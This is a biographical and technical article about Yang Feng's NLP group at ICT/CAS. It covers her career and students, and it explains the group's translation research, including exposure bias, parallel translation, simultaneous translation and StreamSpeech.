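# Yang Feng, natural language processing researcher at the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences

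## Education, career and the research group

Yang Feng (冯洋) is a professor at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ICT/CAS) in Beijing. She leads its group in natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Much of her research is on machine translation, particularly training translation models, running them faster, and simultaneous translation, which begins before the speaker has finished the sentence. Since 2023 her group has also built large language models, the systems behind chatbots, including the multilingual model BayLing and the spoken-conversation model LLaMA-Omni. It also developed TruthX, a method that makes a language model answer more truthfully by changing its internal computations.

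On her homepage, Feng names large language models and machine translation as her main interests. She also has a short biography, *User:Y.feng*, on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. It lists her current focus as "interactive and streaming multi-modal LLMs", meaning models that handle speech or images as well as text and respond while input is still arriving. Her other current topic is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

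The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes eleven researchers named Yang Feng and lists the ICT/CAS professor as *Yang Feng 0004*. In 2025 that entry contained 97 conference papers, three journal articles and 92 preprints, many of which were earlier versions of the conference papers.

### Career

Feng received her doctorate from ICT/CAS. Neither her homepage nor the wiki biography gives the year, thesis title or adviser. She probably finished it in 2011 or earlier, because the wiki biography puts her posts abroad after the doctorate and her homepage dates those posts from 2011.

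She was already working at the institute in 2009. According to ICT/CAS's publication list, she co-authored two system descriptions that year, for the Chinese machine translation workshop CWMT in Nanjing and the international workshop IWSLT. Teams at such workshops run their translation systems on the same test material and compare the scores. The IWSLT entry was a statistical system, the type that came before neural networks. Qun Liu, then a professor at the institute, is the last author of both papers, which makes Liu an obvious candidate for Feng's adviser. But each paper has at least ten authors, so co-authorship is weak evidence of supervision.

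From 2011 to 2014 Feng worked with Trevor Cohn at the University of Sheffield and with Kevin Knight at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California. Her homepage gives these years for both posts together, without the date she moved from England to California. She kept publishing with her old colleagues. *Left-to-Right Tree-to-String Decoding with Prediction*, dated July 2012 in Liu's publication list, is by Feng, Yang Liu, Qun Liu and Cohn. It is about producing a translation from left to right using a grammatical analysis of the source sentence.

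Both biographies go directly from these posts to the present one, omitting a former affiliation that dblp lists without dates, the Center for Speech and Language Technologies at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The best evidence for the dates is *Selected Publications*, the list of papers on Feng's site. It begins in 2017 with four papers, all written with Dong Wang and several with the same other co-authors. Two are about speech (speech recognition, and the recognition of languages and speakers), one is about generating Chinese poetry, and one is about adding a memory to a translation network. From 2018 the co-authors are different. Qun Liu is again a co-author on three of that year's four papers, and ICT/CAS's *Publications* for 2018 includes Feng's work among the institute's own. Since papers come out some months after the research, Feng probably returned to ICT/CAS in 2017 or early 2018.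 None of these sources makes clear what Feng did between 2014 and the Tsinghua period.

They also don't give a date for when she took over the group. According to Liu's curriculum vitae, Liu worked at ICT/CAS from July 1992 to June 2018, part time from July 2012 while also a professor at Dublin City University, and then became chief scientist of speech and language computing at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, the research arm of the Chinese telecommunications company. This suggests that Feng succeeded Liu in the summer of 2018, though she could have been running the group's daily work before then, since Liu was mostly in Dublin.

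### The group at ICT/CAS

The group belongs to the institute's Key Laboratory of Intelligent Information Processing. Its permanent staff is small. The ICT/CAS faculty page (*教师*) lists Feng as the group's only professor, along with one guest researcher and a secretary. Students write most of the papers, usually with a student as first author and Feng as last.

According to ICT/CAS, the group works mainly on machine translation and human-computer dialogue. The institute says the group has completed or is working on more than fifty projects, including international projects and others funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the National Key R&D Program, the older 863 Program for high technology and the Science and Technology Support Program. It lists Huawei, Tencent and Baidu as research partners. The group also developed a translation system for more than thirty languages,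 including Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian, English, Arabic and Japanese. ICT/CAS says the users of this work include several military regions, the Beijing city government, government departments in Xinjiang and Tibet, and companies such as Huawei, China Mobile and Samsung.

The description is undated, but part of it must be old. China replaced its military regions with theatre commands in early 2016, so that customer most likely dates from before Feng came back. The same goes for many of the honours the group lists. It reports a second prize of the National Science and Technology Progress Award, a second prize from the city of Beijing, the Qian Weichang prize for Chinese information processing, a first prize from the China Electronics Society, and a 2006 award for the best Asian papers at ACL's annual meeting. Liu's curriculum vitae has matching entries for all five, dated between 2006 and 2015.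 The group won these under an earlier generation, and nothing connects them with Feng personally. The group also reports repeated first places at IWSLT and CWMT, a best paper nomination at EMNLP in 2008, and a young researchers' paper prize at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2020, but it doesn't name the people involved in any of these.

The group's research topics under Feng have changed with the field. Its 2018 and 2019 papers are about neural translation and dialogue. Most of its work over the next few years was on faster translation and simultaneous translation, and it began publishing on language models in 2023. According to the ACL Anthology's author page for Yang Feng, in 2026 she published with Mengyu Bu on adding languages to an existing language model, with Zhuofan Wen on making language models generate text faster, with Kehao Zhang and others on language models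 that keep an external memory, and with Yun Hong and Yan Zhou on a chatbot that responds to the emotion in a speaker's voice. She also published with Jilong Zhu on models that overlook small details in images, the only one of these topics that is far from the group's earlier work.

### Students and collaborators

Shaolei Zhang is the clearest example of a student Feng supervised, since Zhang's homepage names her as doctoral adviser. Zhang came to ICT/CAS from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 2020, received a doctorate in 2025 and became an assistant professor at Renmin University of China that August. Zhang's early work was on simultaneous translation. In 2021 Zhang won the streaming track of AutoSimTrans, a competition that Baidu, Huawei and Google organised, with a system that Zhang and Feng described together. Zhang is also first author of BayLing, TruthX and StreamSpeech,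 which translates speech into speech in real time. From December 2019 to December 2021 Zhang worked on a joint project with Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, so the group kept its link with Liu's new employer after Liu left. Feng is not an author of DeepAnalyze, a language model for data analysis that was Zhang's first large project at Renmin.

The group's pages list the other students as members but do not name their adviser. Feng is probably their adviser, as the only professor on the staff.

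- **Qingkai Fang** began a doctorate in 2021, after a degree at the same Beijing university as Zhang, according to a student page from ICT/CAS (2022). Fang's early papers use images to help translation and bring speech and text closer together inside a translation model. Fang is first author of LLaMA-Omni and of its 2025 successor, and was still publishing with Feng in 2026.
- **Shoutao Guo** appears on the undated page ICT/CAS's *Students* and works mainly on simultaneous translation, especially the decision when to wait and when to translate. Guo is first author of a 2026 paper with Feng on translating continuous speech.
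- **Zhengrui Ma** came from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in 2021, as ICT/CAS's *Zhengrui Ma* (2023) records. Ma's subjects are models that produce all the words of a translation in parallel and, later, the generation of speech and text from a continuous stream.

None of these pages gives a post outside the institute for Fang, Guo or Ma.

Chenze Shao completed a doctorate in 2023 and took a job at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, according to ICT/CAS's alumni page for Shao. Shao was the group's main author on parallel translation and wrote a survey of neural machine translation with Feng in 2020. They continued to work together after Shao's doctorate, and the group's publication list on the ICT/CAS site, *论文论著*, includes a 2025 paper on speech models by Ma, Feng, Shao and three others. Shuhao Gu, who studied how translation models can learn new material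 without forgetting the old, also graduated in 2023 and went to Zhiyuan, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Of the master's graduates of 2024, Longxiang Liu joined ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Langlin Huang went to Washington University in St. Louis, according to ICT/CAS's alumni page for Liu.

The career of Wen Zhang, first author of the paper that won the 2019 award, is harder to trace. The bibliographic page *Wen Zhang* lists two affiliations, the ICT/CAS laboratory and Tencent's Beijing company, and at least eight papers between 2018 and 2022. Wen Zhang published two translation papers with both Feng and Liu in 2018, so it is unclear which of them was the adviser. The latest paper in dblp's entry for Wen Zhang is a 2022 paper on translation with the help of images, which does not include Feng. It is unknown whether Wen Zhang is still at Tencent.

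The guest researcher on the faculty page is Min Zhang (张民), a frequent co-author of Feng's since 2022 on translation, speech and retrieval. This is probably the same Min Zhang who has a page at UCAS, the academy's own university. That page describes a professor at Soochow University since October 2013 who led a statistical machine translation team in Singapore for the ten years before. The field and the Chinese characters of the name match, and a Soochow professor would have little reason to have a UCAS page without some tie to the academy, but neither page states the connection outright.

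Fandong Meng and Jie Zhou of Tencent are industry partners, and Meng was formerly part of the group's circle. According to ICT/CAS's publication lists, Meng wrote with Liu on splitting Chinese text into words in 2012 and on one of the early neural translation papers in 2015. Meng and Feng wrote the award paper together, and Meng and Zhou both worked with Feng and Shao on parallel translation. Between 2019 and 2022, Feng's students also worked extensively on chatbots with Zhou and Jinchao Zhang, another regular co-author. In one project they tested whether a chatbot contradicts what it said earlier in the same conversation. In another they entered an international dialogue competition as WeChat AI, Tencent's research team for the messaging service. The partnership must have mattered a lot to a group of students with one professor, though the sources do not give its terms or funding.

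### Honours and service

Feng's main honour is the Best Long Paper Award at ACL's 2019 annual meeting in Florence. The winning paper, *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, addresses the mismatch between training, when a translation model learns from correct words, and later use, when it has to continue from its own. The laboratory had announced the paper's acceptance that May, along with three others, in ICT/CAS's *实验室四篇论文被ACL2019录用* (2019). Just before the conference, camel (2019) counted seventeen candidates for the long paper prize in *ACL 最佳论文开奖在即,华人顶起候选名单的半边天*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

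Feng shares the award with Wen Zhang, Meng, Di You and Liu, and Liu's curriculum vitae also lists it. The group itself claims that this was the first time since ACL's founding that an institution in China had won the prize. The Leiphone report credits the paper to ICT/CAS, Tencent, Huawei and Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the United States.

In 2022 Feng and Shao gave a tutorial on parallel text generation, *Non-Autoregressive Models for Fast Sequence Generation*, at EMNLP, one of the field's large annual conferences. That year she was also one of seven editors of the proceedings of CCL, China's national conference on computational linguistics, which met in Nanchang in October. She also co-wrote the 2024 journal overview of the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition for dialogue systems. Her homepage and wiki biography list no later editorial or conference roles.

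### Basic concepts

Most of this research starts from neural machine translation, in which a neural network learns to translate from pairs of sentences in two languages. The network takes in the source sentence and generates the translation as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In autoregressive generation, each token is conditioned on the tokens before it. For a source sentence x and a translation with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the model computes P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x). Training raises this probability for the human translations in the data. At run time, the model has to choose each token before it can generate the next, so a long sentence takes many steps.

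Researchers usually score machine translations with BLEU, a number from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences, normally one to four words long, that a translation shares with a human reference. IBM proposed it in 2001, according to *统计机器翻译研究的新进展*, a lecture on statistical translation (Liu, 2007). BLEU is easy to compute and repeatable, but it gives a low score to a correct translation that uses different words. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token and then tuned to follow instructions. Most LLMs also generate text autoregressively, and they can translate on request without a separate translation system.

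## Training translation models and making them faster

Feng began in statistical machine translation, which builds translations using rules and probabilities learned from translated text. *Left-to-Right Tree-to-String Decoding with Prediction* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2012) deals with systems that start from a grammatical tree of the source sentence and turn pieces of the tree into target phrases. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program keeps a short list of promising partial translations and drops the rest. But partial translations may cover different parts of the sentence, and one can score better merely because the hard part is still untranslated. Feng's program adds an estimate of the score for the untranslated part and updates it as the translation grows. Trained on about 250,000 Chinese-English sentence pairs, the program scored 30.6 BLEU, against 29.5 for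 an earlier left-to-right program and 29.8 for the traditional method. Without the estimate, it ran twice as fast but scored 28.8.

Neural translation had a different weakness, rare words. *Memory-augmented Neural Machine Translation* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a neural system translated as "There are 23-year history of human history". Feng and her co-authors added a memory, a dictionary of word pairs taken from a statistical system. A small extra network estimates which dictionary entry fits next, and the system averages that estimate with the neural model's own. With the memory, the system translated the example as "There have a total of 23 species of chromosomes". The method raised BLEU by 2.7 points with a million training pairs. With 44,000 pairs, it raised the score from 43.9 to 52.9,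 slightly above the statistical system's 52.5. The paper lists Feng at ICT/CAS, Tsinghua and a Beijing company, Huilan, so she was back at the institute by August 2017.

### Exposure bias

The 2019 award paper addresses exposure bias, the mismatch between training a model on correct words and running it on words it generated. One wrong word at run time puts the model in a situation that never came up in training, which makes the next word more likely to be wrong too, and the errors accumulate.

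Samy Bengio and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2015, scheduled sampling, which sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training. In *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Zhang, Feng and colleagues pointed out a further problem, which they called overcorrection. It comes from the loss that training reduces, which is the sum, over all positions, of −log of the probability that the model gives to the word in the human translation. Suppose the human translation is "We should comply with the rule" and the model writes "abide" instead of "comply". The right next word is now "by", but the fourth word of the human translation is "with". Training therefore raises the probability of "with", and the model learns to write "abide with the rule".

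### How the 2019 method works

At each position, the method picks an "oracle" word from the model's own predictions. It feeds the model either the correct previous word, with probability p, or the oracle word, with probability 1 − p. The model then predicts the next word, and the method computes the loss as usual.

There are two ways to pick the oracle:

- **Word level.** The program takes the model's scores for the previous position, adds random noise to each, and picks the highest. The noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this formula (Gumbel noise), picking the highest score amounts to drawing a word at random in proportion to its probability.
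- **Sentence level.** The model first translates the whole sentence, keeping its three best candidates. The program computes the BLEU score of each against the reference and takes its oracle words from the winner. The candidates must be as long as the reference, so if the model tries to stop early, the program takes its second choice of word instead, and it ends the sentence once the length is right.

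If the reference is again "We should comply with the rule" and the best candidate is "We should abide by the rule", then when the model predicts the fifth word, the correct previous word is "with" and the oracle word is "by". If p is 0.62, the program feeds "with" 62% of the time and "by" 38% of the time. In both cases the target is "the", and the program adjusts the network to make "the" more probable. After many such steps, the model can continue properly from its own "by" as well as from the reference's "with".

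Early in training the model's own words are mostly bad, so p starts high and falls:

p = μ / (μ + exp(e/μ))

Here e is the number of completed epochs (passes through the training data) and μ sets how fast p declines. Zhang and colleagues used μ = 12, which makes p 0.92 in the first epoch, 0.82 after 12 epochs, 0.62 after 24 and 0.37 after 36. They write that p starts at 1, which is slightly higher than the formula gives.

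### Results and later judgement

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Chinese-to-English translation, with 1.25 million training pairs, and on English-to-German, with 4.5 million. They applied it to an older recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, and to the Transformer, the architecture that most LLMs also use. They compared it with scheduled sampling and MIXER, a 2015 method that trains partly on the BLEU score. The Chinese-English scores are averages over four test sets.

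| BLEU | Chinese-English, recurrent | Chinese-English, Transformer | English-German, recurrent | English-German, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.73 | 47.21 | 25.82 | 27.34 |
| Scheduled sampling | 38.94 | not reported | 26.50 | 28.05 |
| MIXER | 38.87 | not reported | 26.76 | 27.98 |
| 2019 method | 40.09 | 48.72 | 27.41 | 28.65 |

The gains over the baselines are between 1.3 and 2.4 points. About half of the largest gain comes from an older idea, scheduled sampling. The word-level oracle without noise is close to scheduled sampling and got the same score, 38.94. The noise and the sentence-level oracle together added the other 1.15 points.

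It is less clear that the gains come from reducing exposure bias. The paper's evidence is that the new model gave 65% of the reference words in 1,000 training sentences a higher probability than the baseline did, but almost any better model would do that. If accumulating errors were the main problem, the gains should also grow with sentence length. The method helped at all lengths, and among the biggest gains were those on sentences of 11 to 20 words and of 71 to 80 words.

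The method also leaves part of the overcorrection problem in place, because it changes the model's input but not the loss. When the model gets "abide" as the previous word, its target is still "with". Feng's group later made this criticism of scheduled sampling in general. In *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Shao, Zhang and colleagues, including Feng, wrote that the model's own words may not line up with the reference, which makes them inconsistent with a word-by-word loss.

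In *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) independently tested the sentence-level version on four language pairs and confirmed the gains, though they were smaller. On English to German, it raised a Transformer from 27.26 to 28.34 BLEU, 0.42 points more than plain scheduled sampling did. They also found that plain scheduled sampling made a model worse at using correct previous words. On German to English, supplying those words at test time raised a normally trained Transformer's score from 34.08 to 35.96, but lowered the score of a model trained with scheduled sampling from 34.65 to 29.84. The second model had learned to rely more on the source sentence and less on its previous words, which is useful when those words are wrong. To counter this side effect, they penalized changes to the parameters that matter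 most for continuing from correct words, which added another 0.27 points to the sentence-level method on English to German.

Engineers at WeChat used a successor to the 2019 method in a 2021 translation competition. In *WeChat Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT21* (2021), they called the original "vanilla scheduled sampling" and objected that its schedule depends only on how long training has run. Their version feeds the model its own predicted word only where the model gives the correct word a high probability. According to *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), it beats the vanilla version by 0.4 to 0.6 BLEU on three language pairs.

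Researchers also disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that it depends on the text. They trained a German-English model on medical documents and then used minimum risk training, a different remedy that scores whole translations sampled from the model. This made no difference on medical text, but on law, computing, the Koran and film subtitles it raised the average BLEU score from 11.2 to 12.0 and cut the share of hallucinated translations from 33% to 26%. Before minimum risk training, the model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". So exposure bias seems to do the most damage on text unlike the training data, and the 2019 tests, which used standard benchmarks, probably didn't show its full effect.

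### Translating all the words at once

The word-by-word loss causes more trouble in non-autoregressive translation, the subject of Feng's work with Chenze Shao. A model of this type, which Jiatao Gu and colleagues introduced in 2018, first predicts the length of the translation and then all its words in parallel:

P(y | x) = p₁(y₁ | x) × p₂(y₂ | x) × … × pₙ(yₙ | x)

No factor in this product depends on another word of the translation, which makes the model fast but also explains its typical errors. Most sentences have several good translations, and the model chooses the word at each position independently of the others, so it may repeat one word and omit another that the sentence needs. Shao and colleagues give the example of a German sentence meaning "There are aggressive cancers and others that are indolent", which their basic parallel model translated as "There are cancers cancer aggressive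 aggressive others are indindent".

The usual loss makes this worse because it compares the output with the reference position by position. In *Non-Monotonic Latent Alignments for CTC-Based Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, Shao and Feng (2022) use the reference "I ate pizza this afternoon". If the model favours "this afternoon I ate pizza", all five words are right but none is in the expected position, so the loss penalises a good translation as if it were nonsense. This is less of a problem when training an autoregressive model, which can tell from the correct earlier words which version to continue. Reducing the loss can also make a good sentence worse. In an example from 2021, "I have to get up and start working" shifts towards "I have to up up start start working", because the garbled version matches the reference in more positions. Shao and colleagues call this overcorrection,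 the term from the 2019 paper.

They solved this by scoring the translation as a whole. One way is to compare bags of n-grams, which are counts of short word sequences regardless of where they occur. With pairs of words, the pizza reference contains "I ate", "ate pizza", "pizza this" and "this afternoon". The reordered version contains three of these four. The loss is one minus the matched share, so it is only 0.25.

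During training, the model produces probabilities rather than a finished sentence, so the program needs the expected count of each pair. For the pair (a, b), this is the sum of pₜ(a) × pₜ₊₁(b) over all positions t. The formula is exact because the positions are independent. With an autoregressive model, the program would have to consider every possible translation.

On 3,000 sentences, the bag-of-pairs loss had a correlation of 0.87 with translation quality, compared with 0.56 for the usual loss. On the longer half of the sentences, the usual loss's correlation fell to 0.44. The comparison somewhat favours the new loss because the quality measure, GLEU, also counts matching word sequences, as the new loss does.

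The other way is reinforcement learning, which samples translations, scores them, and makes the words of high-scoring ones more probable. Giving every word in a sentence the same reward is crude, since a bad translation may have only one bad word. Shao and colleagues therefore estimate a reward for each word by fixing that word, sampling the rest of the sentence several times, and averaging the scores. Their best version took 63 seconds to process text that took 7 seconds with bags of pairs and 1.2 seconds with the usual loss. So they trained with the usual loss for 300,000 steps, then with bags of pairs for 3,000, and with reinforcement learning for only the last 300.

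On English to German, the basic parallel model scored 19.51 BLEU and the improved one scored 25.54. Both ran 15.6 times as fast as an autoregressive Transformer, which scored 27.42. Using the Transformer to pick the best of nine parallel candidates raised the score to 26.35 but reduced the speedup to 9.0 times. These speeds are for translating one sentence at a time. Servers usually translate many sentences together, which reduces the speedup, though it stayed above five times.

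In 2022 Shao and Feng roughly matched the Transformer's translation quality with a much faster model. Their model used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a technique from speech recognition. It produces more positions than the translation needs and fills the extra ones with blanks that the program deletes, so it doesn't have to predict the length in advance. But CTC training still penalizes translations that order their words differently from the reference. Shao and Feng therefore fine-tuned the model to match pairs of adjacent words from the reference, wherever they occur in the translation. They didn't match single words because that would also reward scrambled sentences such as "pizza ate I this afternoon". The model scored 27.57 BLEU at 14.7 times the speed of the Transformer, which scored 27.54.

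The parallel models still depended on a slower autoregressive Transformer, which produced the translations they were trained on because human translations vary too much. The standard Transformer is also a slow baseline. In the same comparison, a Transformer with a much smaller output network also scored 27.61 and ran at 2.7 times the standard speed, though the parallel model was still over five times faster than this smaller Transformer.

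### What changed with large language models

All these results come from a time when researchers trained a separate, fairly small model for each language pair and considered a gain of one BLEU point good. Now that a general LLM can translate on request, few of the scores matter in themselves. Exposure bias is still studied, mainly in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue from its own. According to *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), the resulting error can grow with the square of the length in the worst case, so an answer twice as long could have four times the error. This is a serious problem for models that write long chains of reasoning.

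The common remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the whole answer and the teacher model supplies the target for each next token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this technique to models compressed to use very few bits per number. It traces the idea to scheduled sampling and sequence-level training, the two approaches that Zhang and colleagues had tried to improve on in 2019. On-policy distillation also avoids the flaw that remained in their method, which took its targets from a fixed reference. If the student has generated "abide", the teacher can supply "by" as the next target, even when the reference has "with".

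The drawback is the extra computation, since the student has to generate text throughout training. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods give better results than training on fixed text but are usually slower. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce exposure bias without sampling from the student.

Parallel generation has become more of a supporting technique. In 2024, for example, Zhuofan Wen, Shangtong Gui and Feng sped up a large model by using CTC in a small draft model that proposes tokens for the large model to check. The group has also used parallel generation in live speech translation, where delay matters even more.

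## Translating while the speaker is still talking

Like a conference interpreter, a simultaneous translation system has to trade quality against delay. If it starts at once, it often has to translate words whose meaning depends on something the speaker hasn't said yet. Waiting for the whole sentence improves the translation, but listeners fall behind the speaker. Researchers therefore report both quality and delay, and compare systems at similar delays.

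A read/write policy manages this trade-off by determining at each step whether the system reads another source word or writes the next word of the translation. Most systems can't take back a word once they have written it.

### A fixed delay

The best-known policy is wait-k, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018) of Baidu and Oregon State University introduced in *STACL*. The system reads k words and then alternates between writing one word and reading one. By the time it writes word t of the translation, it has read

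g(t) = min(k + t − 1, |x|)

source words, where |x| is the length of the source sentence. Take k = 3 and the German sentence "Ich habe den Brief gestern geschrieben", which is word for word "I have the letter yesterday written".

| Step | Source words read | Newest source words | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Ich habe den | I |
| 2 | 4 | Brief (letter) | wrote |
| 3 | 5 | gestern (yesterday) | the |
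| 4 | 6 | geschrieben (written) | letter |
| 5 | 6 | none left | yesterday |

At step 2, the system has to guess the verb. English needs it right after "I", but the German verb is still two words away, and "read", "lost" or "sent" would all fit with "I have the letter". If the system wrongly writes "read", the German verb arrives two steps later, too late to fix the mistake. To avoid guessing, the system would have to read all six German words before writing its second English word.

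Guessing works better if the model has practised it. Ma and colleagues trained their models to translate from incomplete sentences. In their example, a Chinese sentence has the word order "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet", and a wait-2 model wrote "met" after only the first four words. It could do so because many training sentences that start with a person in a place are about meetings. On Chinese to English, a model trained for wait-3 scored 36.7 BLEU, while a model trained on full sentences scored 30.2 when it had to follow the same rule. With the whole sentence available, the second model scored 43.2. (These scores use four human references, which makes them higher than most BLEU scores.)

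The same paper introduced Average Lagging (AL), now the usual measure of delay:

AL = (1/τ) × Σ [g(t) − (t − 1)/r], summed over t = 1 to τ

Here r is the length of the translation divided by the length of the source, and τ is the first step at which the system has read the whole source. Each term is the number of words by which the system trails an ideal one that keeps pace with the speaker. In the letter example, r is 5/6 and τ is 4. The four terms are 3, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4, and AL is 2.7 words. For speech, researchers measure AL in milliseconds. The formula counts only the time spent waiting for input, not the time spent computing.

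### Learning when to start

A fixed delay is longer than necessary for easy sentences and too short for sentences like the German one. Shaolei Zhang and Feng made an early attempt at a more flexible method in *Universal Simultaneous Machine Translation with Mixture-of-Experts Wait-k Policy* (2021). Different parts of one network use different delays, such as wait-1, wait-3 and wait-5, and the network weights their results according to the sentence. A single model could then translate at any delay, but the user still had to choose a fixed k.

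Zhang and Feng (2023) went further in *Hidden Markov Transformer for Simultaneous Machine Translation*, where the model learns when to start translating each word. The training data contain translations but not the right starting moments, so they treated these moments as the hidden part of a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which a chain of unseen states produces the observed results.

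For each target word, the network computes K candidate states. For target word i, the first candidate uses L + i − 1 source words and each later candidate uses one more. With L = 2 and K = 4, the candidates for the second word of the letter example use 3, 4, 5 and 6 source words, so the last one includes the verb. Each candidate proposes a word and has a confidence between 0 and 1. At run time, the program writes the word proposed by the first candidate whose confidence reaches 0.5. If none does, it writes the last candidate's word.

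Training adds up the candidates instead of picking one. Suppose a word has three candidates with confidences 0.2, 0.5 and 1 (the last is always 1). The program would stop at the first with probability 0.2, at the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at the third with the remaining 0.4. Now suppose they give the correct word probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, because only the third has the verb. The total probability of the correct word is

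0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46

Training raises this total, for example by lowering the first two confidences, which shifts weight to the third candidate. The model therefore learns to wait for the verb without anyone labelling the right moment.

For a whole sentence, the sum covers every sequence of choices z = (z₁, …, zₙ):

P(y | x) = Σ over z of Π over i of P(yᵢ | zᵢ, earlier words) × P(zᵢ | zᵢ₋₁)

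The last factor is the probability of choosing a candidate given the previous choice. It is zero if the new candidate requires having read fewer source words than the previous one did. Even a five-word translation with four candidates per word has up to 1,024 possible sequences of candidates. The program avoids listing them all by keeping a running total for each candidate and extending the totals one word at a time.

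This sum alone would reward waiting, so Zhang and Feng added a penalty for delay. Without the penalty, AL rose from 3.5 to 6.7 words and the score by only 0.8 BLEU. They also trained every candidate to produce the correct word in case the program stops at the wrong moment, and this added about 1.5 BLEU. When they trained on only the most probable sequence of choices instead of the sum, the model always took the earliest candidate, and its score fell from 29.3 to 24.0.

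One of their test sentences begins "Sie schienen einen Autounfall zu erwarten" ("They seemed to expect a car crash"), where the German word for "expect" comes last. After writing "They seemed to", the model had low confidence in "be" (0.09) and twice in "have" (0.14 and 0.07). Once "erwarten" arrived, it wrote "expect" with a confidence of 0.88. The human translation of the sentence ends "it didn't quite happen", but the model wrote "that happened simply not", which keeps the German word order.

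Zhang and Feng tested the model on English to Vietnamese, with 133,000 training pairs, and on German to English, with 4.5 million. On German to English, its learned timing scored about 2.8 BLEU more on average than the same network with a wait-k rule. They also compared one fixed candidate per word, which amounts to wait-k, with the best number of candidates at each level of delay:

| Delay level | One candidate: AL | One candidate: BLEU | Several candidates: AL | Several candidates: BLEU |
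|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.57 | 25.57 | 2.20 | 27.60 |
| Middle | 5.86 | 28.20 | 4.74 | 30.29 |
| High | 9.71 | 30.36 | 8.36 | 31.45 |

More candidates aren't always better. At low delay, six candidates scored only 25.69, barely higher than a single candidate. A longer delay also helps less in some languages. On English to Vietnamese, increasing the delay from 3.1 to 9.6 words raised the score by only 0.9 BLEU, probably because both languages normally put the verb between subject and object.

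These tests use text, and the German-English test set is written news. Interpreters hear unedited speech and do more than choose when to speak. Ma and colleagues note that they routinely leave things out. Zhang, Yang and Nakamura, who are not part of Feng's group, argue in *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* that the actions of reading source text and writing its translation are not enough. They add actions for cutting a sentence short, dropping material, summarizing part of it and using pronouns. Such omissions would tend to lower a system's BLEU score, because the reference translation includes everything. So although a high score is good evidence about timing, it is weak evidence that a system could replace an interpreter.

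### Speech in, speech out

The group moved closer to real use with StreamSpeech, which translates speech directly into speech. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) presented it at ACL's annual meeting in Bangkok. Earlier systems usually chained together separate programs for recognition, translation and speech synthesis, so errors in one program carried over to the next. StreamSpeech trains a single network on all of these tasks together.

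The network takes in sound in chunks of, for example, 320 milliseconds. Within a chunk it can use earlier and later sound, but it can't look ahead to the next chunk. It then does several things with the result:

- A recognition component finds the source words in the speech.
- A fast parallel component makes a rough translation, which the system uses only to count how many target words the speech so far covers.
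- A slower autoregressive component produces the actual translation.
- A final parallel component turns the translation into codes for short pieces of sound, and a separate program converts these into audio.

The first two components determine when the system translates. Both use CTC, the technique with blanks that the group also used in its work on parallel translation, to find where in the audio each word belongs. Suppose the system is translating from French and has written two English words. It waits until the recognition component finds a new French word. If the rough translation of the speech so far now has three English words, the system writes a third word and produces the sound for it. Otherwise, it waits for more speech.

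The rough translation is less fluent than the autoregressive one it controls, but it is good enough for counting. On French to English, the rough translation scored 23.8 BLEU and the autoregressive one 32.6, but their accuracy on single words was almost the same, at 60.9% and 62.4%.

Zhang and colleagues tested StreamSpeech on CVSS-C, a benchmark for translating French, Spanish and German speech into English speech. They transcribed the English output with a speech recognizer and computed BLEU on the transcript. With complete recordings, StreamSpeech scored 28.45 from French, 27.25 from Spanish and 20.93 from German. UnitY, the best earlier model, scored 27.77, 24.95 and 18.74 and was 3.6 to 4.5 times slower. In simultaneous translation, StreamSpeech scored higher than wait-k at every delay, by about 10 BLEU at the shortest delays.

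Training on different chunk sizes was essential. A model trained only on complete recordings scored 26.90 on complete recordings but 1.42 with 320-millisecond chunks. The model trained on mixed sizes scored 26.47 on complete recordings and 25.34 with 320-millisecond chunks. A single model can therefore serve users who want different delays.

Zhang and colleagues report that the text output was good at an average delay of about two seconds. This delay is hard to compare with a human interpreter's because the recordings are short. Recognizers that wait for the end of each French recording had an average delay of 5.7 seconds, so the recordings must be about that long, and two seconds is over a third of that. The benchmark consists of single sentences that volunteers read aloud, and its English speech is synthetic.

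Zhang and colleagues responded to the objection about computing time by measuring the delay again with computation included. On one consumer graphics card, they found little extra delay, which is plausible for a model with only 70 million parameters. They also acknowledged that StreamSpeech always speaks in the same voice and left voice cloning for later. Hibiki, a later French-English system by other researchers, keeps the speaker's voice. *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation* reports that Hibiki set a new state of the art in translation quality, naturalness and similarity to the speaker.

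### Dividing the work with a language model

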